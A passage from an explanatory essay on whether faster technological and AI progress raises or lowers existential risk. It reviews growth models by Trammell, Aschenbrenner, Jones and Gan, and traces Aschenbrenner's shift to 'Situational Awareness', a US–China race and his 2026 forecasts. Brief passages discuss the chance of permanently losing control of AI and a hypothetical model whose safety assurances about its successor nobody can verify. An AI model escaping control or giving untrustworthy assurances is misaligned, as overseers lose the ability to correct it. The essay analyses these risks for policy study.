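| 1 | 50% | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 84% | 42% | practically zero |

The best speed is twice today's when b is 0.175 and half of today's when b is 2.8. It is never zero, because at zero the world keeps its existing dangers for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally in their December 2025 version that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below that rate society can have more consumption and more safety at once. But a positive best rate could still be higher or lower than the present one.

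Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the paper than this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the paper's statement that the safest growth rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk, and concludes that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". But in the table, changing b alone is enough to make slowing down safer, and nobody knows the value of b.

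Policy can reduce the danger from faster progress, since faster and riskier progress also justifies more spending on safety. In the 2024 version, where the hazard grows with speed raised to a power ζ, a brief acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, so a brief acceleration would lower risk even if the hazard grew with the square of speed. This higher limit applies only once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety. Before that, the limit is 1, and in the simulation society has not yet begun to make them.

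The result also relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so doubling the number of laboratories doubles the cost of that equipment. The authors say their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction directly to AI. He models an AI lab going through 18 months of very fast progress, using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. If safety research achieves nothing, capping the lab's research so that the same progress takes 30 months raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. This result agrees with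 Trammell and Aschenbrenner. But if safety research is as productive as the forecasters think, pausing for a year at the start and moving the lab's research computers to safety work cuts the chance by about 60 percentage points.

In Gan's model, even a pause in which the lab learns nothing lowers the risk by 4.7 points if it comes at the start, because the lab keeps acquiring computers while it waits and then gets through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that haste adds no danger of its own. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13, when the AI in use is already dangerous. All the figures rest on the forecasters' guesses, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, so the 60 points could be badly wrong. Still, the model shows that a proposal to "slow down" can't be assessed without knowing when the lab would pause and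 what it would do meanwhile.

### Is standing still safe?

Economists who model AI alone often find that society should stop developing it at some point. In Jones's work on what he calls the AI dilemma, continuing to develop AI raises consumption but risks extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is essentially his earlier Russian roulette model. Suppose utility is u(c) = 2 − 1/c, as in the previous section, and each AI breakthrough raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The gamble is worth taking until c reaches 5. A society that starts at c = 2.5, where a year of life is worth four years' consumption, should accept eight breakthroughs and then stop. The total risk is 7.7%, regardless of how quickly the breakthroughs happen.

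As Faster, please! notes, Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, which might justify accepting more risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares futures ranging from explosive growth to extinction. According to Leigh's summary of the results, even a small chance of extinction justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and under some assumptions a typical person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

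That preference makes sense only if the world without transformative AI is fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner complain that a growing literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe, and this assumption accounts for most of the disagreement. In the example above, society refuses the ninth breakthrough because it offers only more consumption. If stagnation instead carried a risk of 0.1% a year and the ninth breakthrough would end it, the breakthrough would make up for its own 1% risk in ten years. With Trammell's guess of 1% a century, that would take a hundred years. If the breakthrough does nothing about nuclear weapons or pandemics, it never makes up for its own risk, and Jones's advice to stop still holds.

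Applying the argument for speed to AI requires showing that existing dangers are substantial and that AI would reduce them. The revised paper assumes some danger from existing technology, which has been hard to dispute since nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but it does not show that AI in particular would remove that danger. The aims also differ, since Jones's planner weighs extinction against the pleasures of consumption, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate gives the best chance of survival. Someone could accept both analyses and still have to choose between those aims.

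Leigh thinks the kind of growth matters more than its speed. In his account, risk rises when dangerous capabilities grow faster than defences, and markets encourage this because a company profits from a more capable model, while the benefits of a safeguard go largely to rivals and people not yet born. He says economies are better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". He would screen orders for synthetic DNA to slow dangerous capabilities, and build vaccine platforms and disease surveillance to strengthen defences.

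*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar view based on the earlier models by Jones and Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, they should increasingly put safety ahead of growth. If transformative AI is close, even a few years' head start for protective technology could be valuable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also deny that their paper argues against regulation, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing forward "the day when regulation is severe". Without a policy response, their result covers only an acceleration that brings forward every source of danger and protection equally. If Leigh is right about incentives,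 a boom led by private AI companies is unlikely to do that.

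## How do the views in "Situational Awareness" compare?

In 2021 Aschenbrenner thought AI might matter about as much as the internet. By June 2024, when he published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field) by the end of the decade. He still opposed halting technology, but he now wanted the United States to win a race with other countries, a kind of race his growth model had left out.

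### The change of mind

Aschenbrenner had begun to change his mind by 29 March 2023, when he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Alignment means getting an AI to reliably do what the people running it want. He writes that a couple of years earlier he had assumed plenty of people were working on it, which fits his remark to Yeoh that effective altruists probably overrated the risk from AI. He now counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 or more people in machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were working on how to align superhuman systems.

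Companies were training chatbots by having people rate the answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Aschenbrenner imagined a future model, GPT-7, that designs its own successor in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, along with a method for keeping the successor safe. Nobody would be able to check the code or know whether to trust the model's assurances.

He nonetheless called alignment solvable, because researchers can experiment on today's models, for instance to test ways of detecting dishonesty that don't depend on human ratings. He discounted the slow progress so far because the same amount of effort could not have built GPT-4 either. That is a fair reason not to despair, but it isn't evidence that a larger effort would succeed. He wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, and expressed the same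 optimism in an interview that year with the political commentator Richard Hanania. A reader replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this optimism was dangerous because it encourages AI companies to continue in the hope that someone will solve alignment in time.

His politics changed as well. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he would almost never want heavy government involvement in technology, and that he thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI lab.

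### The argument of 2024

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on past trends in computing power and algorithms. The computing power behind the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms had contributed a similar gain. Together, these gains multiply effective computing power by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. He thought four years of progress had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4), and that another such jump made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

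He also expected developers to remove obstacles that stopped models from using the intelligence they had. On the day the essay came out, he told Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) that GPT-4 could reason through a problem for a few hundred tokens, or word fragments, which he equated with about three minutes of human thought. A model that could stay on track for millions of tokens could do months of work. He guessed that developers would need between six months and three years to build one.

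The trend in computing power is measured, but the comparison to school grades is an analogy, and a model that reasons like a bright student may still be unable to do a job. Aschenbrenner presented this as the single most likely scenario and said he had almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

Aschenbrenner expected that once AI could do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A decade of progress at half an order of magnitude a year is a 100,000-fold gain. Research would have to run at least ten times as fast as before, even though the copies would share a limited supply of computers for experiments. He expected superintelligence to follow quickly.

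In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military consequences of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's. He thought the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

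Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He believed someone could explain the essentials of those algorithms in an hour-long call, and that a thief who copied a finished model wouldn't need them at all. He therefore wanted strict vetting and constant monitoring of the core researchers, which he thought only a government could provide.

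He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defence contracts and a merger of the leading labs. He did not want a chief executive to command what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. He also doubted that regulators could cope with a situation that changed every week. In 2021 he had said that fast growth might be dangerous partly because governments are slow. In "Situational Awareness" he wanted a government to manage even faster change, though he admitted that it might not be competent.

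### 2021 and 2024 side by side

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI changes | Perhaps as much as the internet; he thought forecasts of 20% annual growth were crazy | Superintelligence by 2030; growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible |
| Main danger | Nuclear war and engineered pandemics | New weapons that superintelligence makes possible, and loss of control over AI |
| What speed does for safety | Probably shortens the dangerous period, though he was unsure | Keeps the United States ahead, which gives it time to work on safety |
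| Who must act | Society as a whole, which pays for more safety as it gets richer | The US government, at the head of a democratic alliance |
| What threatens liberal societies | Low birth rates and stagnation | Defeat by an authoritarian rival |

His views on weapons changed less than the table suggests. In 2021 he feared a world where a nuclear weapon costs $10,000. In 2024 he wrote that the cost of destruction has fallen throughout history, and he expected superintelligence to put new bioweapons within terrorists' reach. He cited Daniel Ellsberg on nuclear planning both times. In the interview he treated AI as one danger among several, but by 2024 he thought it would make the others worse.

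He also thought much less time was left. The growth model's time of perils lasts for centuries, long enough for people to get richer and demand more protection. In *Situational Awareness* the worst of the danger arrives within a few years. Growth of 30% a year would double incomes in under three years, so people might still quickly come to want more safety. However, that growth would come only after AI research is automated, which is too late to pay for safety during the most dangerous step.

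Aschenbrenner's view of the threat to liberal societies changed the most. In 2021 he thought they might fade away because liberals have so few children. That would take generations, which would give governments time to try subsidies and people time to change their minds about having children. In 2024 he feared that an authoritarian state, most likely China, would get superintelligence first and rule permanently. A dictator with obedient robots would no longer need soldiers and police, who might refuse orders, and could use AI to monitor every citizen for signs of disloyalty.

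His reason for defending liberty stayed the same. In "Burkean Longtermism" he wanted societies to protect dissent because many of today's convictions will not last. In "The Free World Must Prevail" he says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. By that reasoning, a permanent dictatorship is much worse than a slow decline, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

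The same reasoning should make him wary of an American monopoly on superintelligence. He admits that whoever has it will be tempted to crush opposition, and he relies on the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent this. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. But in his own account of dictatorship, robots remove the need for generals who might refuse. American institutions have restrained a government that depends on human soldiers, but they may not be able to once robots replace those soldiers.

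### Are the two positions consistent?

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, please!, read the revised growth paper as support for faster progress in AI, and the two works have a good deal in common. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner rejects calls to pause AI indefinitely. He is equally critical of the "e/accs", who want to accelerate AI and play down its risks, and calls them the real stagnationists because they expect nothing more than good chatbots. In both works, people also give up something valuable for safety. Rich societies in the growth model give up consumption, and the leading country in the essay gives up part of its lead, for example by waiting six months or moving computers to alignment research. The revised paper came out six months after the essay, so he presumably saw no contradiction.

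But the growth model leaves out conflict between states, as Carl Shulman had objected. Aschenbrenner put that conflict at the centre of *Situational Awareness*, where he also thanks Shulman for discussions. Speed affects safety differently when states have rivals.

In the revised paper, speeding everything up equally does no harm as long as the danger depends only on the level of technology. In a race, a speedup reduces how much safety work the leader can do before it is caught, unless safety research speeds up too. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China and needs six months to make its AI safe. It can take those six months and still be ahead. If both countries then work eight times as fast and the technical gap between them stays the same, China can close it in three months, and the United States would lose its lead during a six-month delay. If safety research also went eight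 times as fast, the six months of work would take about three weeks.

The size of the American lead therefore matters most in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety, while two years might be enough. Some of his proposals, such as moving researchers to a secure site, could well slow American labs down. He accepted them because theft would wipe out the lead however fast the labs worked.

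Aschenbrenner told Yeoh in 2021 that a single transition might be safer to approach slowly, and by 2024 he was describing a transition of that kind. Because the United States and China are rivals, they would have to agree to slow down.

Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that arms control is stable only when cheating gains little. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could both cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win outright with a secret programme. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on AI and in return get a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

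This plan could provoke an attack, as he partly admits. A country that expects to lose permanently has a strong reason to strike its rival's data centres first, and he called the early incentives for such strikes "tremendous". Offering the deal sooner would give China less reason to attack. His own figures also suggest that a programme would be hard to hide, since he told Patel that the leading training cluster of 2028 would use ten gigawatts, more than most US states. A government could still use known data centres to break an agreement, so inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing, which is harder than finding them.

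*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and doesn't properly consider a pause. It uses securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a matter of national security by describing it as one. On this view, his forecast is itself risky, because a government that expects a race will prepare for one and give its rivals reason to do the same. That risk is a good reason to try diplomacy early, though it doesn't answer his point about cheating.

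An August 2024 reply on the national-security website Lawfare mainly argued that if AGI took a decade longer than Aschenbrenner thought, there would be time for safety research and for building trust between governments, and desperate measures to win by 2027 would be unnecessary. The article cited a survey in which AI researchers put a 50% chance on automating work like their own by 2060. Progress since then has made such a late date much harder to believe.

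Rob Bensinger accepts the short timelines, but in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* he objects that alignment research is unlikely to make vastly superhuman AI safe in the near future, so no plan should depend on it. If he is right, a two-year lead isn't enough, and winning the race gains little.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology have held up better than those about politics. Stephen Witt, in a New Yorker profile quoted in Prajan's (2026) *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, credits him with correctly predicting spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about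 political coalitions. Looser export controls and commercial deals went against the tighter security Aschenbrenner had expected.

In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* rated three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. He had expected them to lag a couple of years behind the best models. If anyone can download a capable model sooner than that, guarding the American labs protects less of the lead.

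It is not yet clear whether AGI will arrive by 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. This is quick progress towards the automated researcher Aschenbrenner described, but these tasks are much shorter than a whole research project.

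The government project he forecast isn't due until 2027 or 2028. The United States and China began talks before either had won the AI race, earlier than his plan implied. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is far short of a treaty, so Aschenbrenner could still be right about how hard one would be to reach.

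The political forecasts matter most for safety. If AI arrives when he predicts but the secure government project does not, private companies will race each other and foreign spies will take what they build, which is the outcome he warned against.

Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2030 in the 2024 essay, but now expects it sooner. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that he expects 2027 alone to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. He argues that AI has already sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of two to three.

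He also expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He admits that he assumed the curve behind those dates and did not fit it to data, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). The dates are therefore much weaker evidence than OpenAI's record of completed tasks.

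The letter went to investors in his fund, also called Situational Awareness. The fund lost 67% in July 2026 and sold most of its public portfolio to the trading firm Citadel, but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Stanciuc (2026) describes the collapse in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. Neither figure is strong evidence about his AI forecasts, because returns also depend on timing, borrowing and what other investors already expect. For example, a fund that borrows two dollars for each dollar of its own loses about two-thirds of its own money when the shares it holds fall by 22%, even if AI then develops exactly as its manager predicted.
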